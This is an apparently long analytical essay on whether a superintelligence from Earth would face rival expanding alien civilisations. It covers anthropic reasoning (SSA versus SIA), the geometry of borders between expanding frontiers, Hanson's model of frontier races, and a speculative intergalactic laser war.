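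Even the smaller territory, with 100,000 galaxies, would have as many stars as 100 Milky Ways, since the Milky Way has as many stars as about 1,000 of these average galaxies. A sphere containing 100,000 galaxies would have a radius of about 230 million light-years, and one containing 30 million would have a radius of 1.5 billion. A superintelligence from Earth would therefore have the nearest galaxies to itself, and its rivals would take nearly all of the more distant ones.

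### The case for being alone

Hanson and colleagues assume that grabby civilisations are common enough to fill the universe, but life may be too rare for that. The Drake equation, the usual way to estimate the number of alien civilisations, multiplies the number of suitable planets by the fraction that produce life, the fraction of those that produce intelligence, and so on. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord replace the single best guess for each factor with a range of possible values. They find a large probability that there is little or no alien life, even with optimistic estimates from earlier work.

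A civilisation may have no rivals even if the expected number of civilisations is huge. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that life arises on one planet in a thousand and a 50 per cent chance that it arises on one in 10⁴⁰. The expected number of planets with life is then enormous, but there is still an even chance that no other planet in the observable universe has life.

The origin of life is the most uncertain factor, because nobody knows how it happened. In the paper's model, the expected number of times that life arises on a suitable planet has a median of one and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* uses an estimate of about 5 × 10²⁰ rocky planets in the observable universe. Together, these figures imply about a one-in-three chance that the expected number of origins of life on all those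 planets combined is less than one, and the expected number for intelligent life would be lower still.

Life could also start easily but fail to become complex. *SSC Journal Club* (2018), a blog review of the paper, describes how an early genetic system might improve in ways that prevent better ones from developing. Evolution could then stop, or slow so much that complex organisms would not have had time to appear anywhere.

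The lack of visible aliens makes the pessimistic estimates more likely, because we would have a better chance of seeing life if it were common. Life on Earth may be only weak evidence that life is common, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where life arose, however rare such planets are. How much we can infer from our own existence is disputed, and the answer affects the estimates more than any astronomical measurement so far.

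### What our own existence tells us

Someone who accepts the self-sampling assumption (SSA) reasons as if they were a random member of a reference class, such as all civilisations at humanity's stage of development. This favours theories that make our situation typical of the class, whatever the size of the class. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours theories in proportion to how many observers they predict in exactly our situation.

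A reader's comment on the blog review illustrates how much the choice between SSA and SIA matters. The example starts with a 50 per cent chance that the universe contains exactly one technological civilisation, a 40 per cent chance that it contains ten, a 9 per cent chance of a thousand and a 1 per cent chance of a million. If the reference class is technological civilisations, SSA leaves these probabilities unchanged, because every case contains at least one. SIA weights each probability by the number of civilisations, which raises the chance of a million to 99 per cent and lowers the chance that ours is the only one to one in 20,000.

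Olson applies SIA to expanding civilisations in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*. If α is the peak rate at which such civilisations appear per unit volume, and *v* is their speed as a fraction of light speed, then the unsettled share of the universe is exp(−α*v*³*s*), where *s* depends on cosmic expansion and on how the rate has changed over time. To represent complete ignorance about α, Olson gives each order of magnitude equal weight, so the prior density is proportional to 1/α.

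SIA then multiplies this density by α, because civilisations like ours should be more numerous where expanding ones are. It also multiplies by the unsettled share, because we arose in a galaxy that nobody had taken. The two factors of α cancel, leaving

*p*(α) = *v*³*s* exp(−α*v*³*s*).

Civilisations cannot be too rare, or there would be few like ours, and they cannot be too common, or someone would have taken the Milky Way already. Averaging over the resulting distribution of how common they are gives an expected 1/*v*³ − 1 expanding civilisations visible from Earth, and a probability of 1 − *v*³ that at least one is visible. Olson also calculates how much of the universe would stay empty forever if a search of the whole sky found nobody.

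| Speed of expansion (fraction of light speed) | Expected number visible now | Chance that at least one is visible | Share left empty forever, if a full search finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 124 | 99% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 88% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 49% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.6% |

Hanson and colleagues assume that we would already have noticed any visible grabby civilisation, but Olson treats the question as open until there has been a thorough search. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), rivals would remain likely even if a search found none, provided they expanded quickly. If they expand at 80 per cent of light speed, the average value of α, which sets how often they appear, corresponds to about 29 new expanding civilisations every billion years in a volume the size of the reachable universe.

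Olson considers SIA the weakest part of this argument. In a well-known thought experiment, a philosopher who accepts SIA keeps betting on the theory that predicts more observers, even as strong experimental evidence against that theory accumulates. Olson also finds it suspicious that SIA makes most of the cosmological details irrelevant.

In earlier models, Olson used SSA. He assumed that humanity arrived at a typical time among civilisations at its stage and worked out which α would make that true. This requires forecasting how many habitable planets will exist trillions of years from now. It also means, oddly, that a more hostile early universe makes expanding civilisations more likely to be visible today.

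The Center on Long-Term Risk compared both assumptions in one model, with uncertain values for the number and difficulty of hard steps, the habitability of planets and the speed of expansion. Under SIA, many grabby civilisations will almost certainly appear within the region Earth could reach, while under SSA there is about an 85 per cent chance that none will. The SSA result depends heavily on whether planets around red dwarfs can support advanced life. If they certainly can, rivals are likely under SSA too, because humanity's early arrival then needs some other explanation, such as a deadline.

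Earth's share also varies widely across the model's simulated worlds. In the world that best fits the evidence, about 7,000 grabby civilisations arise in a volume the size of the observable universe, or about 300 per reachable volume, and a civilisation from Earth gets around 0.1 per cent of what light could reach. In another, 150 arise in the same volume, or about seven per reachable volume, and Earth's civilisation gets 31 per cent.

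An agent could act as if it accepted SIA without actually accepting it. Suppose it cares about the total welfare of everyone and regards itself as choosing for every agent in exactly its situation. If civilisations are common, many agents make the same choice and it does more good or harm, so the agent should give that possibility extra weight. The Center on Long-Term Risk finds that such an agent should act as though many rivals exist. An agent that cares about average welfare should act more like someone who accepts SSA, though it might still plan for rivals if it expected trade with them to be very valuable.

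### If there are no hard steps

The most popular candidates for hard steps in human origins are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each appears to have happened only once, and the gaps between them average 840 million years, with the longest only two or three times the shortest. This is roughly what the hard-steps model predicts. Mills and colleagues, however, question whether hard steps are needed to explain human origins at all.

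Newer estimates of Earth's future fit the model better than Carter's. He assumed life could last until the Sun left its main phase, about five billion years from now. In more recent models, land plants, or the whole biosphere, would last another 1 to 1.9 billion years. On those estimates, humans appeared after 70 to 80 per cent of the time available rather than half, which suggests more hard steps than the one or two Carter proposed.

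Mills and colleagues offer another explanation for the timing. Early Earth may have been unsuitable for complex cells or animals, so evolution had to wait for the environment to change. Once conditions were right, each change might have happened fairly predictably. A change that happened several times could still look unique today if the other lineages in which it occurred died out. They do not claim to have disproved hard steps, but their explanation can be tested. Finding oxygen-rich atmospheres on many Earth-like planets, for example, would suggest that photosynthesis is not a hard step.

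If intelligent life did not require hard steps, it could be much more common, and it would be harder to explain why nobody seems to have settled the Milky Way. Perhaps suitable planets are rare, or very few civilisations expand. The case that humanity is early would also be weaker, because long-lived planets would lose much of their advantage. Within the grabby model, a lower exponent spreads the starting dates of civilisations more widely, so each civilisation gets more galaxies and meets its first rival later. Evidence against hard steps could therefore suggest that life is more common without suggesting that rivals would arrive sooner.

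### Slow or hidden civilisations

Hanson and colleagues assume that all expanding civilisations spread at the same speed. In defence, they suggest that competition within each civilisation would favour the groups that spread fastest, and that conditions are much the same everywhere on large scales. If speeds varied, fast civilisations would take a disproportionate share of the universe, and slow ones would be easier to see from outside. The empty sky is therefore evidence against large numbers of old, slow civilisations, but it is little evidence about those travelling near light speed.

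The sky's apparent emptiness is also weak evidence against civilisations that expand without visibly changing anything. Olson mentions that some might hide until late in cosmic history to avoid influencing possible competitors. Hanson and colleagues consider a milder case in which settled regions look only slightly different. Astronomers might then find faint circular boundaries in the sky, and its apparent emptiness would no longer rule out slow expansion.

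A more radical possibility is that quiet expansionists already control large parts of the universe, perhaps including the Milky Way. They would let life evolve in their territory but prevent any new civilisation from becoming powerful enough to challenge them. They might stay hidden to avoid enemies, hold their scattered civilisation together or study young civilisations.

Both anthropic assumptions can support the idea that some civilisations stay quiet. Grabby civilisations prevent observers like us from arising in their territory, and quiet ones allow it, so SIA favours universes with more quiet civilisations. In a universe with both kinds, SSA suggests that we are more likely to live in quiet territory. These arguments do not show that the scenario is probable overall, because its prior probability is low. A civilisation that captures most of a star's light is hard to hide, so staying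 quiet would mean giving up resources. A single group that broke the rule could also become visible, unless the others stopped it.

Quiet expansionists would also weaken the explanation for why humanity is early, because they would not at first stop new life from arising. They might do so after meeting hostile rivals, but this adds another assumption. If they exist, a superintelligence from Earth could meet opposition from an established power as soon as it tried to leave the Solar System, rather than compete with a rival for empty galaxies.

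### The paradox of grabby observers

The argument from human earliness has a problem even if hard steps are real. Hanson and colleagues reason that if observers on planets around red dwarfs greatly outnumbered observers like us, we should expect to be among them, so they look for something that would prevent those observers from existing. Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, applies the same reasoning to grabby aliens. Grabby civilisations that filled the universe would presumably contain far more observers than young planets do, so we should expect to belong to one.

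The obvious reply is to compare humanity only with civilisations that arose independently, because we know we are not grabby aliens. Barta argues that the same reasoning would let us exclude observers around red dwarfs, since we know we are not among them either. Compared only with independent civilisations around stars like the Sun, humanity is not early, so no deadline is needed to explain its timing.

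Barta considers several ways to escape the paradox, including giving up SSA, and finds that most have drawbacks, but acknowledges some support for the view that red dwarf planets are hostile to life. Another possibility is that grabby civilisations contain few observers. If unconscious self-replicating machines filled galaxies, for example, we would not expect to find ourselves among them. Barta finds it implausible that civilisations would expand so far without populating their territory. A superintelligence might do so if its goals did not require conscious beings, but this is speculation.

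The choice of reference class is therefore too uncertain for humanity's early date to be strong evidence of rivals. Rivals may still exist, since SIA supports their existence without relying on earliness. Whether planets around red dwarfs can support complex life is easier to investigate than the choice of reference class. If astronomers found good evidence that they cannot, most of the earliness puzzle would disappear.

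### Whether anyone else expands

Rivals could also be absent because other civilisations do not expand. Hanson and colleagues argue that even if expansion is rare, a few expanding civilisations could fill the space that thousands of others left empty. They think selection would tend to favour groups inclined to spread, as it often has on Earth when new territory became available.

They also estimate how rare expansion would have to be for other civilisations to have existed nearby. With an exponent of 6, more than 10,000 civilisations would have to stay non-grabby for each grabby one before we should expect one other civilisation to have existed in the Milky Way. If each civilisation lasts a million years, the ratio would have to exceed ten million before we should expect one to be active there now. So if a civilisation such as ours has a good chance of expanding, the Milky Way has probably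 never held another, and we are unlikely to find alien neighbours.

SIA makes it more likely that most civilisations never expand. Our observations are most common in universes with many young civilisations and few expanding, or "grabby", ones, because grabby civilisations prevent others from arising. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's best-fitting world, only about 2.5 per cent of civilisations like ours become grabby. This reduces the chance that Earth will produce an expanding civilisation, but the same world still contains thousands of rivals.

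The sky would also look empty if expansion between galaxies were impossible, but a superintelligence that knew it could settle distant galaxies could rule this out. Other civilisations would then have to be rare, late, hidden or unwilling to expand. Learning that expansion is possible should therefore make the superintelligence somewhat more confident that rivals exist.

### What is lost if others take the space

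If rivals exist, most galaxies that Earth's probes could reach will be settled whether or not those probes ever leave. The value of sending them then depends on how Earth's civilisation would use that space compared with the others. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (Riché, 2025) sets out two hypotheses about this. The civ-saturation hypothesis is that other civilisations would eventually take most of the resources that humanity's descendants could claim. The civ-similarity hypothesis is that they would produce about as much value from each unit of resources as humanity's descendants would. Together, the hypotheses imply that whether humanity expands matters much less than how good its civilisation would be if it did.

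A simple formula shows how the two combine. Let *e* be the probability that a galaxy would otherwise stay empty, *u* the value of settling it from Earth and *w* its value if someone else settled it instead. The expected gain from settling it is then

gain = *u* − (1 − *e*)*w*.

If nobody else would take the galaxy, *e* is 1 and the gain is *u*. If there is a 90 per cent chance that others would take it, and they would get 80 per cent as much value from it, the gain falls to 28 per cent of *u*. If *w* is negative, because the others would use the galaxy harmfully, the gain is greater than *u*.

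Riché quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks one could reasonably give a 90 per cent probability that aliens would settle the star systems humanity would otherwise have settled, and expect them to create similar value there. Ord replies that humanity is more likely to be alone in the region it can affect, though he thinks the alternative is plausible enough to take seriously.

There is even less evidence about what aliens would value. Civilisations able to cross space might have faced similar pressures and developed similar goals, such as a concern for cooperation. But human values could depend on details of the human brain or culture. People are more compassionate than many other animals, which might make their descendants better than average, but they also have a history of genocide and factory farming. Riché suggests assuming that humanity is typical in this respect unless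 better arguments appear.

Riché concludes that if both hypotheses are true, longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, should put less effort into preventing human extinction and more into making sure that any civilisation from Earth has good values. One suggestion is to give early AI systems an active preference against settling space. People could remove this preference once they knew that the systems would accept correction. If a system's other goals turned out to be bad, the preference would leave more of the universe to other civilisations.

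A superintelligence would judge the loss by its own goals. If it wanted to fill the universe with one kind of object that nobody else cared about, *w* would be close to zero, and it would lose nearly all the value of each galaxy that a rival took. If it valued happy lives wherever they occurred, and expected others to create them, it might lose very little. It could then have little reason to race, especially given the harm from conflict, which the formula leaves out. Brian Tomasik, whom Riché also quotes, warns that having more agents compete for the same region could itself be dangerous.

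## Where the border falls when two expanding civilisations meet

In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson works out which galaxies each of two expanding civilisations would get if they started billions of light-years apart, neither shared nor fought, and each kept the galaxies it reached first. Each civilisation's frontier, the outer edge of the volume it has settled, advances at the same speed in all directions. The border therefore runs through the places that both frontiers reach at the same moment.

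### Deriving the border

Ordinary time is awkward for this calculation because light covers less comoving distance each year as space expands. Conformal time is rescaled so that light covers equal comoving distances in equal intervals. A short interval d*t* of ordinary time counts as d*t*/*a*(*t*) of conformal time, where *a*(*t*) is the scale factor. A conformal year is as long as an ordinary year now, and will be as long as two ordinary years when cosmic distances have doubled.

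Conformal time can run out even in a universe that expands forever, as *Exact and Perturbed Friedmann-Lemaitre Cosmologies* (2007) proves for a broad class of models. By Olson's figures, 16.7 billion conformal years remain, which makes the reachable radius 16.7 billion light-years, slightly more than Ord's figure.

In conformal time, a frontier can keep a constant speed *v* even though a single coasting probe slows down, because settlers stop, gather local resources and launch again at the same speed relative to the nearby galaxies. Hanson and colleagues compare the frontier to an aeroplane, whose engine and drag set its speed relative to the surrounding air. A constant speed is a less accurate approximation for probes that coast all the way to distant targets.

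Let B start a conformal time δ after A. A's frontier reaches a point at distance *r*ₐ from A's home after a time *r*ₐ/*v*. B's frontier reaches the same point, at distance *r*ᵦ from B's home, after δ + *r*ᵦ/*v*. Setting the two times equal gives

*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ = *v*δ.

If A and B start together, every point on the border is equally far from both homes, so the border is a flat plane halfway between them. Otherwise, the distances differ by a fixed amount, and the border is one sheet of a hyperboloid that curves around B. On the straight line between the homes, which are a distance *D* apart, the border lies at

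*r*ₐ = (*D* + *v*δ)/2.

A's head start therefore moves the border by half the distance that A's frontier covers before B starts. If A's frontier covers the whole distance *D* in that time, it reaches B's home before B can launch anything, and B gets nothing.

### What a head start is worth

In this example, the two civilisations' homes are 3 billion light-years apart and their frontiers advance at 90 per cent of light speed. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has detected such a civilisation. In the table, B starts expanding today, and the volume on B's side of the border comes from Olson's formula.

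| A's head start (conformal years) | Border's distance from A on the joining line (billion light-years) | B's territory, as a share of what it could settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 1.5, plus 450 light-years | 57% |
| 100 million | 1.545 | 56% |
| 1 billion | 1.95 | 42% |
| 2 billion | 2.4 | 25% |
| 3 billion | 2.85 | 6% |
| 3.33 billion | 3 | 0% |

If A and B start at the same time, B keeps more than half of what it could settle alone, because A takes territory on only one side. B gets nothing if A starts more than about 3.3 billion conformal years earlier, which is about 3 billion ordinary years. The two figures differ because space was smaller in the past, so light covered more comoving distance in each ordinary year.

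If B's rival has a thousand-year head start, B loses about one part in four million of its territory. At Ord's count of 20 billion reachable galaxies, that is some 2,000 galaxies out of more than 8 billion. The two sides' probes would reach these galaxies within a thousand years of each other. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, allows roughly one thousand to ten thousand years for probes to multiply and seed a galaxy. The first side to arrive might therefore not have firm control when the second arrived, so the rule that the first arrival takes everything is least reliable in these galaxies.

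A civilisation that finishes its research a few centuries sooner therefore gains almost nothing against a distant rival. When it arises matters far more. In one of the simulations by Hanson and colleagues, with six hard steps and expansion at half of light speed, the middle half of starting dates runs from 15.2 to 21.2 billion years after the Big Bang. With twelve hard steps and three quarters of light speed, it runs from 13.5 to 16.0 billion years. A civilisation has little control over its starting date, which depends mostly on when its planet formed and how quickly life evolved there.

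The distance between the homes determines how long a civilisation can delay before its rival shuts it out. If the homes were only 300 million light-years apart, a head start of 333 million conformal years would be enough for A to shut B out. For factions on the same planet, *D* is zero, so whichever launches first gets every galaxy if the probes are equally fast. The conclusion that a few centuries hardly matter applies only to rivals whose homes are far apart.

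### When one side is faster

If A and B have different speeds, the border satisfies

*r*ₐ/*v*ₐ = *r*ᵦ/*v*ᵦ + δ.

A head start gives A the same lead in time everywhere, but the lead from greater speed grows with distance. In the example with homes 3 billion light-years apart, suppose that both sides start together and A is 1 per cent faster. Along the line between the homes, the border then shifts about 7.5 million light-years towards B, as far as it would if A had a 17-million-year head start and the speeds were equal.

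This strengthens the case for finishing research before launching. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that A waits a thousand years to launch at 99.1 per cent of light speed, while B launches now at 99 per cent. If they start 3 billion light-years apart, A's delay moves the border about 500 light-years towards A along the line between them, but its extra speed moves the border about 757,000 light-years towards B.

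A large difference in speed also changes the shape of the border. If both civilisations start at the same time, the ratio of the distances to their homes is constant along the border, so the border is a sphere enclosing the slower one's home. If A expands at 90 per cent of light speed and B at 50 per cent, the border is 1.07 billion light-years from B in the direction of A and 3.75 billion in the opposite direction. Unopposed, B's probes could have travelled 8.35 billion light-years.

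This calculation assumes A's probes can fly straight through B's territory to reach galaxies behind it. If B can stop them, they have to go around. *A Geometric Perspective on First-Passage Competition* (Blair-Stahn, 2012) analyses this kind of contest mathematically and compares it to crystals growing from different seeds, where the faster crystal wraps around the slower one. The detour gives B more space on its far side, where its territory would extend 5.7 billion light-years instead of 3.75 billion. But A still surrounds it, and B ends up with 2 or 3 per cent of the volume it could have settled alone.

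Differences this large are unlikely if mature civilisations all approach the same practical speed limit. Unequal speeds seem more likely if one side chooses to expand slowly or launches before its technology matures.

### Seeing a rival before setting out

Olson also considers a civilisation, B, that is about to expand when it sees another, A, already expanding. The best case for B is to see A at the very beginning of its expansion. Light has then had just enough time to travel from A to B, so A's head start in conformal years equals the distance *D* between them in light-years. Even in this case, B gets only (1 − *v*)/2 of the line joining their homes.

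Suppose the homes of A and B are 3 billion light-years apart and both sides expand at 90 per cent of light speed. By the time B sees A's first settlements, A's frontier is already 2.7 billion light-years out and only 300 million light-years from B. If B launches immediately, the frontiers meet halfway across the remaining gap, 150 million light-years from B's home.

The table applies Olson's formula to this case at several common speeds.

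| Common speed (fraction of light speed) | B's territory, as a share of the reachable universe | B's territory, as a share of what it could settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 4.4% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 6.9% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 4.7% | 6% |
| 0.99 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

B does best if the practical speed limit is about three quarters of light speed. In the limiting case where A is fairly close, the border is nearly a cone around B, and B gets a share (1 − *v*)/2 of the sphere it could have filled alone. The volume of that sphere is proportional to *v*³, so B's territory is proportional to *v*³(1 − *v*), which is largest at *v* = 3/4. Above that speed, B loses more to A's head start than it gains from its own greater reach. This optimum arises because both sides have the same speed limit, and B would still benefit from being faster if A's speed stayed the same.

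The distance to A has little effect on B's final volume. Over a wide range of speeds, that volume changes by less than a factor of two as A's distance increases from just outside our supercluster to 8 billion light-years, about the farthest at which Olson expects any civilisation to be visible. A nearer rival leaves less space between the two, but its light takes less time to arrive, so its head start is also smaller.

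If two civilisations have homes 3 billion light-years apart and expand at less than about 8 per cent of light speed, they never meet, even though B can see A, so neither takes territory from the other.

### When two rivals enclose an observer

A civilisation that sees two rivals may find that it will run into one of them whichever way it expands. Olson calls such a civilisation trapped. Suppose both rivals are at distance *D*, B sees both at the start of their expansion, and an angle θ separates them in B's sky. B's most open direction is directly away from the midpoint between them. If *X* is the distance that light leaving B today can still cover, B's probes can get as far as *vX* in that direction. Each rival started *D* conformal years earlier, so its probes can reach *v*(*X* + *D*) from its own home. B is just trapped when all three civilisations can barely reach the same point. The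 law of cosines then gives

(2*X* + *D*)*v*² − 2*Xv* cos(θ/2) = *D*.

Two rivals 3 billion light-years away can trap B if they expand faster than a critical speed. That speed is 89 per cent of light speed if the rivals are 60 degrees apart in the sky, 76 per cent at 90 degrees, 60 per cent at 120 degrees and 29 per cent if they are on opposite sides. Two randomly placed rivals have an even chance of being more than 90 degrees apart. So if fast expansion is practical, a civilisation that saw two rivals would probably be trapped.

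A trapped civilisation could still hold a great many galaxies, but its territory shrinks rapidly as the common speed rises above the critical value. These are also the most favourable cases for B, because each rival has only just become visible and Olson leaves out any whose light has not yet reached B. B could see two distant rivals, conclude that one direction was open and later meet a third rival there.

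### Why fast expanders give little warning

The light from A's first settlements reaches B after *D* conformal years and A's frontier arrives after *D*/*v*, so B has *D*(1/*v* − 1) conformal years of warning. For a rival 3 billion light-years away, that is 3 billion years if A expands at half of light speed, 333 million at 90 per cent and 30 million at 99 per cent. Even 30 million years is ample time for research. But if A and B both expand at 99 per cent of light speed and B waits until it sees A before launching, B's probes can get only 15 million light-years towards A before the two frontiers meet.

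This short warning is also why a young civilisation is unlikely to see a fast expander at all. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, turns this into a general formula. If expanding civilisations have settled a fraction *h* of the universe, the chance that an observer in the unsettled part can see at least one of them is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^(1/*v*³ − 1).

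The formula does not depend on the date or on how often such civilisations arise. If half of the universe is already settled, the chance is 99 per cent when the civilisations expand at 0.5 times the speed of light, 23 per cent at 0.9 times and 2 per cent at 0.99 times. The formula assumes that settled galaxies look different from unsettled ones.

Civilisations that expand faster also cover less of the sky we see. Olson models a case where humanity arrived much later than most civilisations at its stage, which makes expanding civilisations about as common as he considers plausible. On average, their territories would cover 98 per cent of the sky if they expanded at a tenth of light speed, 21 per cent at half of light speed and 0.5 per cent at nine-tenths. Better technology would probably make a settled galaxy easier to recognise, but it would also allow faster expansion, which would leave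 fewer settled galaxies in view.

A superintelligence on Earth therefore could not rely on telescopes to find out whether it had time to delay expansion. If it waited until it saw a competitor, it could lose most of the territory it might otherwise have claimed.

### What the geometry leaves out

The model assumes that the border stays where the frontiers meet. Either side might be able to move it by force, depending on how the resources needed for attack compare with those needed for defence. The two sides might also agree to a different border, or to share some galaxies. Olson offers the model as a starting point for studying such interactions, and suggests that a superintelligence with unified control and simple goals might be predictable enough for game theory to describe.

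Matter is also less evenly spread than the model assumes. Olson tested whether the frontier would be smooth on a simulated map of 44,215 galaxies within 500 million light-years of a starting galaxy. Probes could jump up to 60 million light-years at a time, and each new settlement launched more. The shortest route to a galaxy was on average only 1.1 per cent longer than the straight line, with a standard deviation of 0.85 percentage points, so the frontier was close to a sphere. But at 500 million light-years, one standard deviation is about 4 million light-years, thousands of times the effect of a thousand-year head start, so the local arrangement of galaxies could easily decide which civilisation gets a particular one.

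The approximation is worse for small territories. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) says that territories smaller than the scale at which the universe looks uniform could differ substantially from spheres. Equal volumes may also contain unequal amounts of matter, since galaxies cluster in filaments with large voids between them. A civilisation could therefore gain a rich cluster or nothing from a small shift in the border.

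When a civilisation has several neighbours, each galaxy still goes to whichever civilisation reaches it first, but the border of each territory is made of many pieces. In the simulations by Hanson and colleagues, the earliest civilisations tend to get the largest territories, while late ones fill the gaps between them. The simulated territories are much smaller than those in the two-civilisation example, so the same shift in the borders affects a larger share of each. Even so, at 90 per cent of light speed, a thousand-year head start over every neighbour would add less than one galaxy on average to a territory of 100,000 galaxies, and about 30 to a territory of 30 million.

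## Racing to claim space and holding it afterwards

The borders in the last section assume that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. But a probe that has just landed on an asteroid controls almost nothing, and a rival's probe could land on a neighboring asteroid a century later. To keep its claim, the first arrival needs either enough industry there to defend it or rivals who agree to leave it alone.

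Building the industry could require the probes to multiply for up to ten thousand years, and during that time they have little claim to the space beyond having arrived. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 chapter about life at the edge of a wave of colonists a million years from now, Hanson assumes that settlers soon become harder to dislodge, because even a moderately developed settlement could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to take it.

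Agreements to divide up space would be hard to rely on. Factions from Earth could divide the galaxies between them before launching anything, but someone would have to enforce the division against probes that nobody can catch. Aliens who have never been in contact cannot have agreed on anything. Once two civilisations have met, recognising each other's claims could still be useful, because a border that both accept takes fewer resources to guard.

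If nobody can enforce ownership of empty space, everyone who wants it has a reason to hurry. Nobody gains much by attacking settled space if defending it takes few resources. Separate literatures on racing and war cover these two claims.

### Selection at the frontier

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a race for space that nobody owns. In the model, a seed lands at an oasis, which is a star or some other concentration of resources in nearly empty surroundings. It grows into a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. Let *R* be the resources that the colony can spend on seeds, *C* the cost of each seed and *A* the number that must set out for one to survive the journey. The average number of daughter colonies is then

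*G* = *R*/(*CA*).

Suppose that *G* is greater than 1 for the colonists at the leading edge. Some of them could launch a little earlier, or send their seeds a little farther, and still leave enough survivors to carry on. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge, and this can continue until *G* falls to 1. At a stable leading edge, each colony therefore spends everything it can on seeds, and on average only one of those seeds survives to found another colony. Colonists who use resources for anything else fall behind, so after enough generations the leading edge contains only those who spend on going farther and faster.

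The same pressure affects how they build the seeds. If the risk of destruction is the same for every light-year, halving it reduces *A* to its square root. A colony that had to launch a trillion ordinary seeds would need only a million seeds tough enough to halve the risk, so it could spend up to a million times as many resources on each.

Racing colonists might wait at each stop before launching again. The speed of the frontier depends on both how fast they fly and how long they stop. If seeds travel 100 light-years at 90 per cent of light speed, and each colony grows for 50 years before launching, the frontier advances at 62 per cent of light speed. A shorter stop would save time, but the colony would be smaller and could launch fewer seeds. Hanson shows that with a constant risk per light-year, the fastest colonists wait until their local growth begins to slow.

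Colonists who fall behind find the best oases already occupied. They settle for poorer ones, stay longer and invest more in finding vacant places. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists use up whatever supports rapid growth and ignore resources that would take a long time to exploit.

This outcome depends on several assumptions. Colonists must differ in how they expand, and their descendants must inherit the differences. Technology must have stopped improving, or latecomers with better seeds could overtake the leaders. Neighbouring oases must gain little by working together. Hanson notes that people far behind the frontier have recently competed well against people on the frontier because of economies of scale, which the model leaves out.

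The home system must also be unable to control the colonists after they leave. While it is still growing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who breaks away. Once its growth slows, it can never catch the colonists at the front. In Hanson's extreme case, a central government ensures for a million years that all colonists have nearly the same personality and prevent their neighbours and descendants from changing. If they all wanted to expand slowly, expansion would be slow. Unlike several competing superintelligences, a single one that controlled every launch and could copy its goals reliably would come close to this case, because its colonists would have no differences for selection to act on.

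Selection also needs many generations, and the literature disagrees about whether there would be many. Hanson assumes that no seed can travel a million light-years quickly and reliably in one voyage, while Armstrong and Sandberg describe probes that fly directly from the Solar System to galaxies billions of light-years away. If such flights are practical, probes could reach most galaxies in one journey from home, and selection would have little time to act between galaxies. The disagreement depends largely on how much dust lies between galaxies. Even without selection, a few colonists who wanted to win at any cost could start a race by working out the fastest strategy for themselves.

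Hanson claims only modest confidence in all this, estimating at least a 5 per cent chance that the assumptions apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

### How much a race would waste

Neither of Hanson's accounts says what share of the universe's resources a race would destroy, and the plausible range is enormous.

A single planner would waste very little. In *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong calls settling every reachable galaxy "easy" (the quotation marks are his). Even the slowest launch programme that he and Sandberg considered would occupy a Dyson swarm for only about two millionths of the Sun's remaining life. A reckless race between factions could waste far more, but a race confined to the Solar System could destroy at most the resources of one star among hundreds of billions in the Milky Way. The loss becomes serious only if the race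 continues, with the colonists of each star using up the resources they find there to reach the next.

How much matter racing colonists could use up depends on whether they can take stars apart. The Sun contains about 99.8 per cent of the mass of the Solar System, so colonists who used only planets, moons and asteroids would consume less than one part in 500 of the matter around a star like ours. Taking the star apart using only its own light would take tens of millions of years, because it takes that long to give off the energy needed to lift its matter away. A frontier moving at half of light speed would cross the Milky Way in about 200,000 years, so colonists trying to stay at the front could not wait that long.

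A mature civilisation might have better sources of energy. By Sandberg's formula, if it could turn matter entirely into energy, it would burn nine tenths of its matter to launch the rest at 99.5 per cent of light speed. If colonists did this at every stop, little would remain. The share of matter lost could therefore range from a fraction of 1 per cent to nearly all, depending on engineering that nobody has attempted.

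What happens after the frontier passes is also uncertain. The 1998 paper expects few colonists to stay behind, and uses this to explain how a wave of aliens could have passed through our region and left it looking empty. The 2008 chapter points out that leaving a few colonists behind would disadvantage the leaders so little that selection against it would be weak. Those few could soon refill every oasis using resources the racers had ignored. Hanson also mentions that slower waves could follow the first and exploit its leftovers. A wave moving at 79 per cent of the first one's speed would cover about half the volume. If either happened, much of what the racers left would eventually be used.

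### Lasers between galaxies

Millidge considers what happens after settlement by imagining a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda. Each side is technologically mature and controls the energy of every star in its galaxy. Wiblin presents the same argument in a talk he recorded in March 2026.

The attacker's fastest weapon is light. Dyson swarms throughout its galaxy could aim their lasers at a single spot in the defender's, and the defender would get no warning because no signal could arrive before the beam. Millidge gives the combined power as 10³⁵ watts and says it would vaporise Earth in ten microseconds, while Wiblin says a few microseconds. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so at that power it would take about a millisecond. Ten microseconds would be right for 10³⁷ watts, which is closer to the total output of the Milky Way's stars. The error doesn't affect the argument,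 because nobody could react in a millisecond either.

It matters more how tightly the attacker could focus the beam. Light spreads as it travels, and at a distance *L* the radius of the spot is

*r* = 1.22 *λL*/*D*,

where *λ* is the wavelength and *D* is the width of the aperture, meaning the mirror or array that sends the light. Millidge suggests that apertures thousands of kilometres wide could focus a beam on a spot with a radius of a few hundred kilometres. The table shows what the formula gives for Andromeda's distance of 2.5 million light-years and a wavelength of one micron, a thousandth of a millimetre.

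| Width of aperture | Radius of spot |
|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 29 million km |
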